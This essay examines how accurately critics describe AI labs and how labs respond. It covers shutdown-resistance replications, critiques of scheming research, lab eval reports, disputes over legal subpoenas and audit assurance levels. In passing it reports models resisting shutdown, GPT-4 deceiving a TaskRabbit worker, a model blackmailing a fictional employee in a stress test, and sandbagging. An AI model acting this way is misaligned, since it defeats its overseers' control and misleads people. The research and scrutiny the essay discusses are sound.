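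Scores for the newest models on these exact puzzles are hard to find. But AI systems have since solved famous open problems in mathematics, so it is no longer plausible that Apple had found a fundamental barrier to reasoning. Apple may well have been right about the narrower finding that the models of early 2025 made mistakes when carrying out long procedures by hand.

### Test results without an explanation

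Lab staff can't check an argument that nobody has written down. In June 2025, Zach Stein-Perlman, who ran the AI Lab Watch scorecard, published *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*. He complained that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic reported their tests for dangerous abilities without explaining why the results meant their models were safe.

One of his examples was OpenAI's report on o3. OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of being able to help novices create known biological threats, and so hadn't yet crossed its threshold for high risk. It reported four tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting. The model matched or beat human experts on three of them, and did so well on the other that OpenAI thought the test was close to its useful limit.

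A reader would naturally take these scores as a sign of danger. To justify the opposite conclusion, OpenAI needed to give another premise, perhaps that good written answers don't make up for a novice's lack of laboratory skill, and to say what score would change its mind. Stein-Perlman found neither in the report. OpenAI's conclusion may still have been right, as the later laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues suggests, but readers couldn't have known that from what OpenAI published.

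Stein-Perlman also argued that the companies got less out of their models than a determined user would. On one set of AI research tasks, Anthropic's testers got a score of 0.21 from Claude Sonnet 3.6, while the evaluator METR had previously got 0.51 from the same model. Anthropic noted that the scores weren't directly comparable. Stein-Perlman said he was assuming that Anthropic had tested the model less effectively, and that there might be a good reason for the difference. Google DeepMind once raised a model's score from about 0.15 to 0.72 just by recalculating it to allow several attempts.

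Nobody who identified themselves as lab staff commented on the LessWrong post. When a reader asked what difference any of this made, Stein-Perlman said he didn't expect test results to affect companies' decisions much in practice.

Anthropic staff answered a related critique of the Claude 4 system card. The critic suspected that Anthropic had kept adjusting the model until it passed the company's alignment tests, in which case passing would prove very little. Two of the card's authors said this described their process poorly, but they agreed that an outsider would have to take a lot on trust. One wished they had investigated and documented more about whether the model could hide its abilities. The critic had guessed wrongly about the process and still got a long, friendly answer. It probably helped that the critic had written only that there "seems to be" a rule of adjusting the model until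 it passes.

Nobody seems to have repeated Stein-Perlman's review for the 2026 system cards, so it isn't clear whether labs explain their reasoning better in them. Labs have become more willing to admit uncertainty, as Anthropic did in its February 2026 policy and OpenAI did when it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as high-risk. A company that assumes a model is dangerous no longer has to explain why the model's high scores don't mean it is dangerous, but it must show that its safeguards work.

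### A critique of research on scheming

In July 2025, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute, published a much broader critique. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compared research on scheming, in which AI systems covertly pursue goals that people didn't intend, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. Those projects seemed successful until the psychologist Herbert Terrace recorded every session with a chimp called Nim and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the signs.

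They made four main criticisms. The first was that researchers rely too much on anecdotes. For example, people often repeat a story from OpenAI's GPT-4 system card in which the model pretended to be blind to persuade a worker on the website TaskRabbit to solve an online test for it. They tend to leave out that a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing.

Summerfield and colleagues also found that many studies lacked proper controls. In one, researchers told models to give wrong answers to dangerous questions, and the models did. Models that simply follow instructions would do the same, so the result is poor evidence that models hide their abilities for reasons of their own.

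Their third complaint was that the field had no clear theory of what would count as scheming. They suggested replacing the frightening details of a test with harmless ones. For example, a model could be told to recommend one dessert and then learn that another is better. People wouldn't see wavering between desserts as a threat to humanity, but a model that wavers between finishing its task and shutting down may be doing the same thing. Google DeepMind's experiment was similar in that it changed the instructions and kept the rest of Palisade's scenario.

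Finally, they objected to language that implies more than the evidence shows, such as writing that a model "pretends" to obey. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, who had worked on several of the studies, disagreed, saying that avoiding such words would make papers much harder for the public to understand and bring almost no scientific benefit. But he welcomed the critique and was sympathetic to its points about anecdotes and controls.

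Hubinger also disputed how Summerfield and colleagues had described an Anthropic study in which models blackmailed a fictional employee to avoid being replaced. They had written that the researchers "admit" in supplementary material that the scenario left the model few other options. Hubinger replied that Anthropic had prominently described the scenario as a stress test, not normal use. If so, Summerfield and colleagues' wording was unfair, but the error is peripheral because the scenario was contrived whether or not Anthropic said so prominently. Aengus Lynch, the study's lead author, told Transformer in *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* that the team had deliberately closed off the harmless options one by one.

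Others used the critique to support broader claims. David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser and an opponent of heavy regulation, said it showed that such tests rested on "a flawed methodology, effectively designed to grab headlines". Séb Krier of Google DeepMind wrote that most scheming papers "skip basic scientific rigor", as Transformer reported. The institute's researchers had said that they wanted better methods because they took the risk seriously. They had also praised some studies, and singled out one led by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research for its strong control condition. Greenblatt still felt that people were lumping his work in with the rest.

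A critique of a whole field is easy to misuse in this way, and each researcher can easily decide it is about somebody else. Harry Mayne, an Oxford doctoral student who studies AI tests, thought the core recommendations were hard to argue with. In *AI Safety Researchers Should Care About Eval Quality*, he suspected that people really disagreed about how far the criticisms applied to existing work. AISI has since worked on better methods itself, and in April 2026 it published research on how a model's surroundings affect its behaviour.

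### What helped people make progress

After Palisade released the code for its shutdown tests, one reader rewrote the instructions to explain how the model would score points, including for allowing a shutdown. In 100 runs of each model, o3 and o4-mini never avoided shutdown, and codex-mini avoided it once. When the reader added a warning that the model would never run again, no model resisted more than twice in 100 runs. These results are further evidence against a strong drive to survive, although the reader had refined the wording by trying it on two of the same models.

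BlueDot's *Shutdown resistance revisited* describes a course project in which a student repeated the experiment in a week. With Palisade's instructions, o4-mini resisted in about 15 of 100 runs, compared with 23.4 per cent of Palisade's 1,000 runs. A gap that large would arise by chance only about one time in twenty, so something else may have differed slightly between the two experiments. With Google DeepMind's instructions, the model never resisted. The student didn't need inside information or a lab's permission to check either side's claim.

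It also helped that Palisade and Apple had made claims specific enough to be proven wrong. One person can test in an afternoon whether models can solve River Crossing with six pairs and a boat for three. Testing Stein-Perlman's claim that companies' reports "mostly" don't support their claims would require reading all the reports and deciding what counts as support. Stein-Perlman's individual examples were specific enough to answer, but the companies would have had to disclose the missing reasoning.

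When researchers state the conditions of an experiment, others can find out why two results differ. Palisade Research now says that most experiments like its own are "existence proofs", which show that a model can do something under certain conditions but reveal less about when and why it does. Perry's statement to Congress didn't specify any conditions, so nobody could test it.

People also have to be willing to correct themselves. Lawsen kept the mistaken calculation in an appendix and explained what was wrong with it, so readers could see which of the objections to Apple still stood. Palisade's clearest instructions had reduced resistance, while the Google DeepMind team's had eliminated it. The team tried Palisade's wording in its own version of the test and found that it worked less well. It reported that result too, which gave readers a reason for the difference other than a mistake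 by Palisade.

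## Does the demand for accuracy protect companies from criticism?

Some critics argue that demanding accuracy mainly protects companies when labs hold the records and decide which ones to release. Anyone with Palisade's code can rerun its shutdown tests, but outsiders can't check what happened in a board meeting or read results a lab chose not to publish. A critic who guesses wrongly about them loses credibility, while the lab usually faces no consequences for withholding the information. If people also check accusations more strictly than praise, they will think better of labs than the evidence justifies.

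Nobody seems to have measured how large this effect is. The evidence for it comes from forum arguments, former employees and the two sides of a legal dispute.

### A selective demand for rigour

Gabriel Alfour, a critic of the AI companies, posted an essay on LessWrong arguing that nice people are too reluctant to recognise their enemies. His example was Greenpeace. He thought anyone who wants to fight climate change with nuclear power and market mechanisms should see Greenpeace as an enemy, though not as stupid or evil. His main evidence of Greenpeace's position was a 2019 letter to the US Congress that Greenpeace USA signed with more than 600 other organisations.

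One reader thought Alfour was probably right but hadn't established his conclusion. The letter he cited was mostly about fossil fuels, and a group that signs a joint letter may not agree with every line. Greenpeace's Wikipedia entry would have been a better source, because its introduction describes the group as opposed to nuclear power. The reader proposed that anyone who writes something likely to make people think worse of a real person or organisation should cite sources as a journalist would.

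Alfour called this a "selective demand for rigour" and said it produces a very strong bias towards positive opinions. He thought the same attitude helped explain why LessWrong members had supported DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic while those companies raced to build more powerful AI. He preferred norms of politeness, which restrict how people criticise but not what they can accuse someone of.

Demanding documents only for bad stories about a lab could bias the public picture in its favour. Suppose a lab does ten good things and ten bad things, and outsiders can document three of each. If people repeat all the good stories but only the documented bad ones, 10 of the 13 stories they repeat will be favourable. If they demand documents for the good stories too, they will repeat three of each, and the bias will disappear.

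But equal standards fix this only if evidence of good and bad conduct is equally available. If the lab releases documents about eight of the good things and two of the bad ones, people who demand documents for everything will hear that 80 per cent of its conduct was good. Alfour's objection therefore still has force in a community that holds praise and accusations to the same standard.

The reader replied that higher standards should make criticism better, not milder, and would not have downvoted Alfour for attacking Greenpeace twice as hard if he had backed up his claims. The reader guessed that a community's criticism becomes more effective as its norms get stricter, and thought that almost every group that argues about politics is too careless in criticising opponents. Alfour disagreed, and neither offered data.

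Vox's reporting on OpenAI's exit agreements suggests that demanding accuracy doesn't protect companies from criticism. Vox made an extremely harsh accusation, but it had the documents, and OpenAI backed down within days. Meeting the standard can also take little effort, since Alfour could have found a better source in a minute.

However, the reader was talking about published criticism, while Alfour was worried about criticism that people keep to themselves. Oliver Habryka correctly claimed that Anthropic had asked staff to sign secret non-disparagement agreements, but he couldn't share his evidence. If LessWrong had strictly required sources, he might have said nothing. Journalists also use unnamed sources, but their editors can ask who the sources are, and forum users have no editor. A more workable rule would be for critics to explain how they know something and how sure they are, which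 Habryka could do without naming anyone.

### How secrecy leads critics into error

Labs can hold their own researchers to a stricter standard when their findings are unflattering. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, a former OpenAI employee described the company's publication review as an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff. These staff searched papers and blog posts for unflattering implications, and most of their comments were about appearances, not scientific quality. The employee said this affected which projects people were willing to start, because nobody wants to spend months on work they can't publish. A former OpenAI researcher also told Transformer that claims about how good AI will be faced a much lower bar than claims about its downsides.

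This testimony covers only one company. The employee who described the review asked for anonymity because of possible retaliation, so readers can't easily check this account of why outsiders know so little. If it is accurate, a critic who reads everything OpenAI publishes will still get too favorable a picture.

Confidentiality agreements have a similar effect because they silence the people who could correct that picture. A commenter on a post by Jacob Hilton, then an OpenAI researcher, worried about the non-disparagement agreements that people had signed with the company. If the best-informed people can't criticise OpenAI, their silence is weaker evidence that nothing is wrong. Outsiders who ignore this will judge the company too generously, but allowing for it means guessing how much bad news is missing.

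Selective disclosure can even make a careful critic wrong most of the time. Suppose labs test 80 per cent of their models for help with biological weapons, but publish only half of the results. A critic finds a system card with no result and concludes that the lab never ran the test. The chance that this is true is

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5) ≈ 33 per cent.

If labs published 95 per cent of their results, the same conclusion would be right 83 per cent of the time. The labs' secrecy has raised the critic's error rate from 17 to 67 per cent, even though the critic's reasoning is the same in both cases.

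A lab's secrecy doesn't fully excuse a critic's mistake, since the critic could have reported only that the result was missing. But when the lab's omissions would mislead almost anyone, the mistake is weak evidence that the critic is careless.

Critics can also make labs more secretive, because a lab that publishes more gives them more to attack. One writer who wants the public to treat labs much more harshly concedes that pressure could discourage openness, especially if it falls mainly on the more transparent companies. An error in a critique of a detailed system card may do more harm than the same error about a company that publishes nothing, because the lab learns that openness brings false accusations as well as true ones.

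### Correcting a claim that few people made

A company can also use accurate corrections to avoid a stronger criticism. Hilton's 2022 LessWrong post, *Common misconceptions about OpenAI*, listed five misconceptions, and commenters argued that several were easier to answer than critics' actual views. Sam Altman and Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, had reviewed a draft, though Hilton said that he had chosen to write the post and that the views were his own.

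| Misconception | Hilton's correction | Commenters' complaint |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI isn't working on ways to align models too advanced for people to supervise | It has a team doing this | Much of its alignment research mainly makes models more capable |
| Most of its alignment researchers left for Anthropic | Of seven people on the main team, four remained and none had joined Anthropic | Many safety-minded people in other roles had left |
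| OpenAI is unaware of the dangers of a race | Its charter promises to help a careful competitor that gets close to success first | It knows about the race and makes it worse |
| Its leaders dismiss the risk of human extinction | They had told staff to expand safety work | They keep building the technology that creates the risk |

The other misconception was that OpenAI was purely a for-profit company, when a nonprofit board had the highest authority. One commenter wrote that "basically no one" held this view or the ones about alignment and the race. The commenter thought that by answering much weaker claims, Hilton appeared to engage with critics without really doing so.

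The figure for the seven-person team was correct but could mislead, because it left out interpretability researchers, who study how models work internally. Their leader, Chris Olah, had gone on to co-found Anthropic. Hilton disclosed elsewhere in the post that most interpretability research at OpenAI had stopped after the split, and later added that the team figure wasn't a complete picture. Whether most alignment researchers had left therefore depends partly on who counts as one.

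The complaint about weak claims is only partly fair. Hilton said he was unsure how common these beliefs were, and people who don't read LessWrong may well have held some of them. Several commenters thought OpenAI's leaders were dismissive of the risk. Hilton also confirmed some unflattering impressions, including that about 100 OpenAI researchers worked on making AI more capable and only about 30 on alignment. He wrote that OpenAI should focus more on alignment, which would be surprising in a pure public relations exercise.

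Some corrections in the discussion were also useful. One critic accused OpenAI's researchers of paying only lip service to alignment, and doubted that they had seriously considered whether their projects might increase the risk of extinction. A former OpenAI researcher replied that he had discussed the risks of WebGPT, a model that could browse the web, with its team early on. He believed better arguments against the project would probably have stopped it. The critic accepted that this disproved the accusation and changed the original comment.

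Hilton had checked the post's claims more carefully than most critics can. By May 2024 he had left OpenAI. He still thought most of his individual points had been true when he wrote them, but he was less sure what OpenAI's leaders had believed or cared about, and he felt the post's overall message was off. In March 2026 he added a warning that OpenAI and its leadership have "a strong tendency to make misleading statements".

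### An error that reassured investors

People inside companies may also be slower to correct errors that help them. In May 2024 TIME published an article about Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with the power to choose some of the company's directors. The trust was due to choose three of the five by that November, but TIME wrote that it had "a limited influence on the company", because the directors it picked would face similar incentives to the others.

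Investors had reason to welcome this. OpenAI's board had fired Altman six months earlier, and Anthropic's investors and clients had asked whether the same could happen there. Brian Israel, Anthropic's general counsel, told them it couldn't. He explained to TIME that even the trust's directors owe legal duties to shareholders.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds of Anthropic called this article materially wrong. For example, he said TIME had confused duties with incentives. All directors have the same duties, but they may own very different amounts of stock. Suppose a hasty release would raise Anthropic's value by 10 per cent. A chief executive with $2 billion of shares would gain $200 million, while a director with $100,000 of shares would gain $10,000. The chief executive would have a much stronger incentive to rush the release, despite having the same duty to shareholders.

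The critic who complained that Anthropic had never corrected the article found nothing literally false in it, but found that it gave a wrong impression of the trust's formal power. The critic thought that giving investors this impression had weakened the trust, because the trust's power depends partly on how strong people believe it is.

Whether the error helped Anthropic depends on who read it. An investor who feared another boardroom crisis would have been glad to read that the trust was weak, while someone worried about safety would have been alarmed. Hatfield-Dodds objected to the article more than a year after it came out, when a critic used it as evidence against Anthropic. That timing would fit a pattern in which company staff mostly notice the errors that hurt the company.

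However, there is little evidence that Anthropic deliberately left the error alone. The critic had inferred that the company sought the TIME article, but another reader was fairly confident that a different critic's blog post had shaped part of it, because TIME examined that critic's worry that large shareholders such as Amazon and Google could overrule the trust. TIME also quoted an outside expert who called governance structures of this kind "extremely illegitimate", which Anthropic probably didn't want. The company may have asked for a correction in private. But it could have published a short explanation of the trust's powers itself at any time.

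### OpenAI's subpoenas

OpenAI went further in early August 2025, when it served two subpoenas, or legal demands for documents, on the nonprofit Encode and its general counsel, Nathan Calvin (Krietzberg, 2025, *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield*). Encode, which has three full-time employees, had opposed OpenAI's plan to become a for-profit business and supported SB 53, a California AI safety bill that legislators were still debating. Calvin spoke to a local news outlet about the subpoena while the bill was pending, but he held back the full story until the governor had signed it. Fortune's *A 3-person policy non-profit that worked on California's AI safety law* (2025) reports that in October he accused OpenAI of using its legal battle with Elon Musk as a pretext to intimidate critics.

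Musk was suing OpenAI over its restructuring, and Encode had filed an amicus brief, which lets outsiders advise a court on a case. Calvin said that Musk didn't fund Encode and had never spoken to it. He wrote that OpenAI might have been able to claim good faith if it had asked Encode only about its funders and any contact with Musk. But a sheriff's deputy also came to his home with a demand that covered private messages to legislators, students and former OpenAI employees.

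Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that subpoenas are a routine part of a lawsuit. He found it suspicious that a safety group would side with Musk, and said Encode hadn't fully disclosed its funding. He also denied that OpenAI had opposed SB 53, saying it had only suggested ways to make the bill consistent with other standards. Calvin described one of these suggestions as an attempt to gut the law, because it would have exempted any company that did evaluation work with the federal government.

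Kwon published the full list of nine requests, which Zvi reproduced in *OpenAI #15*. Six concerned Musk, other named parties such as Meta, or attempts to buy OpenAI. The other three were not limited to these subjects and covered all of Encode's funders, all its documents about OpenAI's governance, and all its documents about SB 53 "or its potential impact on OpenAI". The list supports both accounts to some extent, because OpenAI was clearly interested in Musk but also asked for a great deal that need not have involved him.

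The Decoder reported that the Midas Project received a subpoena nearly identical to Encode's. Michael Page, a former litigator who had also worked at OpenAI, knew of two more nonprofits that OpenAI had subpoenaed. He pointed out that only Encode had filed a brief in the Musk case, but all four had campaigned against the restructuring. Page had worked with several of them, so he wasn't neutral. Kwon said OpenAI sent the subpoenas because groups such as the Midas Project had run campaigns backing Musk's position, which raised the question of who was paying for those campaigns.

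In late August, a magistrate judge ruled that OpenAI had to wait to inquire further into Musk's $97.4 billion offer for the company and any role Meta had played in it (Koenig, 2025, *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role*). That ruling doesn't settle whether the demands on Encode were proper.

OpenAI suspected that a rival was behind its critics, and the critics suspected that OpenAI wanted to frighten them. The journalist Timothy Lee suggested that OpenAI might simply have hired aggressive lawyers and not supervised them closely. That is plausible, but Kwon defended the requests as normal, which makes it harder to believe that their scope was an accident. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, disagreed with Kwon. He wrote that "this doesn't seem great" and that speaking up was possibly a risk to his whole career.

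Whatever OpenAI intended, demanding critics' messages can make their criticism less accurate. Neel Nanda noted that people who had spoken to Encode about SB 53, which protects whistleblowers, would not want OpenAI to read their messages. If such people stop talking to critics, the critics will have to guess more. Legal fees for responding to these demands can also leave a small group with less money for research and fact-checking. Encode had free legal help, which saved it thousands of dollars, or perhaps tens of thousands, according to *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*.

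### Telling a correction from an excuse

One way to tell whether a company is using an error as a pretext is to set the error aside and see whether the company responds to the rest of the critique. Responding only to the error suggests that it wants to avoid the other criticisms, since a company that just wanted to set the record straight would have no reason to stop there.

Hilton does fairly well on this test. He had already partly answered the criticism that would remain if critics replaced "OpenAI is unaware of the race" with "OpenAI knows about the race and makes it worse". He wrote that GPT-3's release had created a competitive spirit around language models, and that if he had to choose, he would probably want OpenAI to slow its work on more capable AI. He also answered questions in the comments. This suggests that his corrections were honest, but he was speaking for himself, so it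 is weak evidence about Altman or Murati.

OpenAI does worse in the dispute over the subpoenas. It deserves some credit for responding to the complaint, but it left the most important question open. Calvin had described a deputy knocking on his door as he sat down to dinner. Kwon replied that deputies often deliver legal papers as a part-time job and that this one had called ahead. If so, the visit was less sinister than it sounded, but Calvin's main complaint was about what OpenAI had asked for. Kwon answered that lawyers routinely ask for "all" documents and then negotiate, but Calvin said his side had objected and OpenAI had never replied. Kwon also didn't explain why a lawsuit about Musk required documents about a state bill that had nothing to do with him.

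The test works only if some of the criticism is still valid after the correction. If Northlight shows that it tested Vega for biological weapons risks, it has refuted the accusation that it skipped those tests, and readers can't infer anything from its silence afterwards.

Silence can also have an innocent cause. In the argument about Anthropic's trust, the critic replaced "control" over board appointments with "influence in practice" and suggested remedies, including full-time trustees with their own staff. Hatfield-Dodds answered some of the points but not these suggestions, then left the discussion. He may have been avoiding them, or he may have been tired, the reason he had given for not answering Ellen's essay in detail. He was also posting in his own time, so his silence isn't Anthropic's. A company in a lawsuit may have legal reasons to say nothing even when it has a good answer.

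Critics can also abuse the test by rewriting an accusation every time a company answers it, so they can always claim that the latest version is unanswered. It is fairer to judge a company by its response to the first corrected version, as long as that version is specific enough to answer.

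## What makes outside scrutiny credible to a lab?

Critics can reduce the number of errors they make, but they can't stop a lab from using the remaining ones as an excuse not to act. Critics without access to a lab avoid errors mainly by checking their claims and wording them carefully. Evaluators whom a lab lets inside get much better evidence, but they need the lab's permission to collect it and sometimes to publish it. Their access can make their findings more credible to the lab's staff, but their need for permission can make those findings less credible to everyone else.

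Advice on how to criticise well is common but has hardly been tested. No published study seems to compare how labs respond to the same critique when it follows a given practice and when it doesn't. The evidence comes from arguments among critics, the contract terms that companies and evaluators have announced, and METR's reviews of companies' risk reports.

### Habits that need no access

The easiest habit for a critic to adopt is citing the primary document and saying where in it the evidence is. An engineer can check a quotation from her own company's system card in a minute. If the critic instead cites a news story about the card and the claim is wrong, the engineer has to work out whether the critic or the journalist made the mistake. Citing documents lets other people trace errors but doesn't prevent them, since Hao took her impossible figure for Cerrillos from a government document.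 It also doesn't guarantee that a lab will act, as critics of Anthropic's safety policy found.

Critics should also state how sure they are. In experiments, mock jurors forgave a witness's mistake more readily if the witness had sounded unsure. In November 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, but added that a figure of 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't be surprising, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). If the true figure turns out to be 1.5, that won't embarrass METR. But "twice as fast" is easier to repeat than the range, so many people will probably drop the range.

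A critic who claims only what the evidence supports gives the company less to refute. This advice rests only on individual cases. For example, Palisade's narrow finding about its shutdown tests held up much better against Google DeepMind's objections than the idea that the models wanted to live.

The case for keeping a visible record of corrections also rests mostly on advice. The critic dates each correction, says what changed and leaves the old wording where readers can see it. Lab staff who see that a critic fixed earlier mistakes have some reason to report the next one. But a short list of corrections can mean either that the critic is careful or that nobody has checked, so it helps to say who reviewed the work and which parts they looked at.

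### Sending the draft first

The most disputed habit is giving the criticised party a chance to reply before publication. Lizka Vaintrob, who worked at the Centre for Effective Altruism, wrote a guide for Effective Altruism Forum users on how to do this. She thinks criticism of an organisation's work is more likely to be wrong than criticism of a published argument, because the people who did the work know things the critic doesn't.

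Vaintrob suggests sending the organisation the draft a week or two ahead, with the publication date, a deadline for comments and a note on what may change. Some critics promise to correct any errors, while others won't edit the draft and send it only so that the organisation can prepare an answer. Vaintrob isn't sure which is better. Editing makes the criticism more accurate, but she knows of several critics who got pulled into long exchanges, and suspects that this sometimes ends with nothing published. She suggests setting a limit in advance, such as one round of comments. If the reply shows that the critic's suspicion was wrong, she would still like to see a post explaining the suspicion and what turned out to be true.

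One forum user corrects plain factual errors in a critique before publishing it but prints counterarguments in a box inside the text, so the person criticised can get mistakes removed but not judgements.

Vaintrob treats all this as a soft norm. She thinks critics can skip it when the matter is urgent, or when they have good reason to expect bad faith, hostility or pressure not to publish. They also don't have to first contact people who don't share their basic values, so someone who thinks McDonald's shouldn't sell meat can criticize the company without writing to it beforehand.

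AI labs don't fit neatly into this scheme, because Vaintrob was writing for a community whose members mostly want the same things. A critic may share the safety team's goals and still have good reason to fear the company's lawyers. But critics can often get much of the benefit of sending a draft by asking the lab factual questions instead. For example, a critic could email Northlight to ask whether it tested Vega for biological weapons risks. The question would reveal very little of the argument, and a refusal to answer would be worth reporting.

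Even imperfect checking by the company could help a lot. Suppose a careful critic makes ten claims, each 95 per cent likely to be right. There is then a 40 per cent chance that at least one is wrong. If the company finds and reports four out of five errors, the chance that any error remains falls to about 10 per cent (1 − 0.99¹⁰). The company will probably be less thorough in reporting errors that make it look better.

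### What waiting can cost

A delay matters most when a decision is imminent. A complaint about a model's safeguards is more useful before the release than a week after it, and the company may control the release date.

Drafts can also leak. One forum user described an organisation that promised confidentiality, then forwarded the draft to the exact person the author didn't want to see it. The user thought this was an honest mistake by busy people, but said organisations that want to preview criticism should make it safe to send. The same user found that the worst time to discover new facts was after finishing a draft, because the author may already have spent 30 hours on it. Labs could avoid this by answering critics' factual questions during their research, though they would then spend time on many people who never publish.

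Expecting critics to contact an organisation before publishing can deter criticism, and this is the norm's hardest cost to measure. When the forum's moderators encouraged users to contact organisations in almost all cases before posting criticism of them, one user objected that the critics this deters can't defend themselves, because saying "I wouldn't have posted if I'd had to write to them first" makes a person look lazy. A community can see published errors but not abandoned drafts, so it will tend to notice the norm's benefits more than its costs.

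The same user thought it better to clear up misunderstandings in public, since other readers may share them. That works only if readers return to read the reply, and in the carbon dispute many didn't. It is therefore worth checking a striking number privately before publishing it, though a disagreement about strategy can be public from the start.

The 2023 dispute over Nonlinear, a small organisation that supported AI safety projects, shows the case for and against publishing criticism before its subject is ready to reply. On 7 September, Ben Pace, who helped run LessWrong, published accusations that Nonlinear had mistreated two former workers. Nonlinear denied them. Before publication, it had asked for a week to gather its evidence and threatened to sue for libel if Pace didn't wait. Pace, whose sources feared retaliation, published without waiting.

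Pace wrote that Nonlinear had had about seven employees and interns, but Nonlinear counted 21 over its whole history. One critic of the investigation said this would have been trivial to check, because Nonlinear had the number ready and badly wanted to talk. Oliver Habryka, Pace's colleague, answered that Nonlinear had never had close to 21 people at once. Months after the original post, they were still arguing about the tense of Pace's sentence. One email could have settled the number, which was peripheral to whether anyone had mistreated Alice and Chloe.

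But waiting another week to publish would also have given Nonlinear more time to pressure Pace and his sources. Nobody can know whether readers would have been better informed. An organisation that wants a right of reply weakens its own case by threatening to sue, because the threat gives the next critic a reason to publish without warning.

### What auditors could establish

Brundage and colleagues propose a much more formal kind of scrutiny in *Frontier AI Auditing*. Independent experts would use confidential information to verify a company's safety and security claims, and would compare its conduct with the law, industry practice and its own policies. The paper describes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how far readers can rely on an audit.

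| Level | Length | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal | Most concealment, undisclosed models |
| AAL-2, moderate | Several months or more | Carelessness, selective reporting of tests | Sophisticated fraud, problems in areas nobody sampled |
| AAL-3, high | Years | Most concealment, undisclosed major training runs | Extremely sophisticated deception |
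| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Deliberate deception, even small hidden training runs | Evasion methods nobody has thought of |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They very loosely estimate that an AAL-1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. In January 2026, they considered AAL-3 at least very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible.

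The levels matter because an auditor can be right about everything they examined and still mislead people about the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error. Northlight might let auditors test Vega thoroughly while its engineers use a more powerful model that the auditors never see, or it might change Vega's filters a week after the audit. Outside critics make the same kind of mistake when they draw conclusions about a company from one document, but an audit makes the conclusion sound official. The paper therefore recommends that every audit report state its scope, its exclusions and the reasons for them.

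Most of the rules on independence come from financial auditing. Lead auditors shouldn't own shares in the company they audit, and anyone else on the team should disclose theirs. Payment shouldn't depend on the result. An audit firm shouldn't rely too heavily on one client. Other industries often set the limit at 10 or 15 per cent of annual fees, but the paper doubts that an industry as small as AI auditing could meet it. There should be a waiting period when people move between auditors and labs. The paper makes exceptions because so many of the experts have worked at a lab. For example, a recent employee could do a narrow technical task but not lead the audit.

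Companies would get a chance to correct factual errors in draft findings and add missing context. Auditors would record the company's objections and their own responses, and an arbitrator could settle any remaining disputes. Unlike ordinary critics, auditors could also count it against a company if it refused access without a good reason. An auditor who asks for a particular record and doesn't get it has better grounds for suspicion than a critic who notices that a test result is missing.

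These are recommendations, supported mainly by experience in other industries. Some of the paper's many contributors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, evaluators that would benefit if labs wanted more audits. These contributors also know better than most people what evaluators can't currently see.

### Who may publish what

By late 2026, two labs had given outside evaluators access on terms that both sides described publicly. In *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026), Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it would help malicious people or competitors. Instead, it has begun giving a METR team "employee-like access", and METR will publish its conclusions.

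Six METR employees received company laptops, office space and roughly the same tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic gave up any veto over their reports. It can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and model architectures, according to Сизов's (2026) Ukrainian account of the announcement, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, but it can't reveal what Anthropic removed.

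A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as its first embedded assessors. Sam Altman had promised in September that evaluators would have employee-like access. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, wrote in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access isn't comparable to an employee's.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
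|---|---|---|---|
| Announced size or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks |
| Redactions | Narrow categories fixed in advance | Confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Other limits on publishing | No company veto | Needs OpenAI's confirmation or separate evidence for what employees say | Nothing about models used only inside OpenAI |
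| Can describe the effect of redactions | Yes | Yes | Yes |

If an OpenAI employee tells Apollo something important, Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, according to a statement by Apollo quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). This protects OpenAI from an evaluator who misunderstands a remark. It also gives OpenAI a way to keep an accurate but awkward remark out of the report, although Apollo may say that OpenAI declined to confirm something. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this freedom to explain the limits on its work an essential part of the agreement.

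OpenAI can also ask evaluators to delay publication. The seven principles it published for outside assessors in September include time to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). A delay makes sense if an evaluator has found a flaw that hackers could use. It is harder to justify if the evaluator has found that OpenAI ignored its own policy, since an attacker can't do much with that.

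The restriction on internal models may matter more than the redactions. Transluce will examine at least one internal model but can't publish results about it. A lab's newest models are often available only to its staff, so the public report will cover models that outsiders could already test to some extent. The board's Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety at OpenAI, will get the full version. That helps if the aim is to change OpenAI's conduct, but it does less for the public.

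Critics thought the terms fell well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed to have permission to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She said conversations with staff "help you find your blind spots". OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list.

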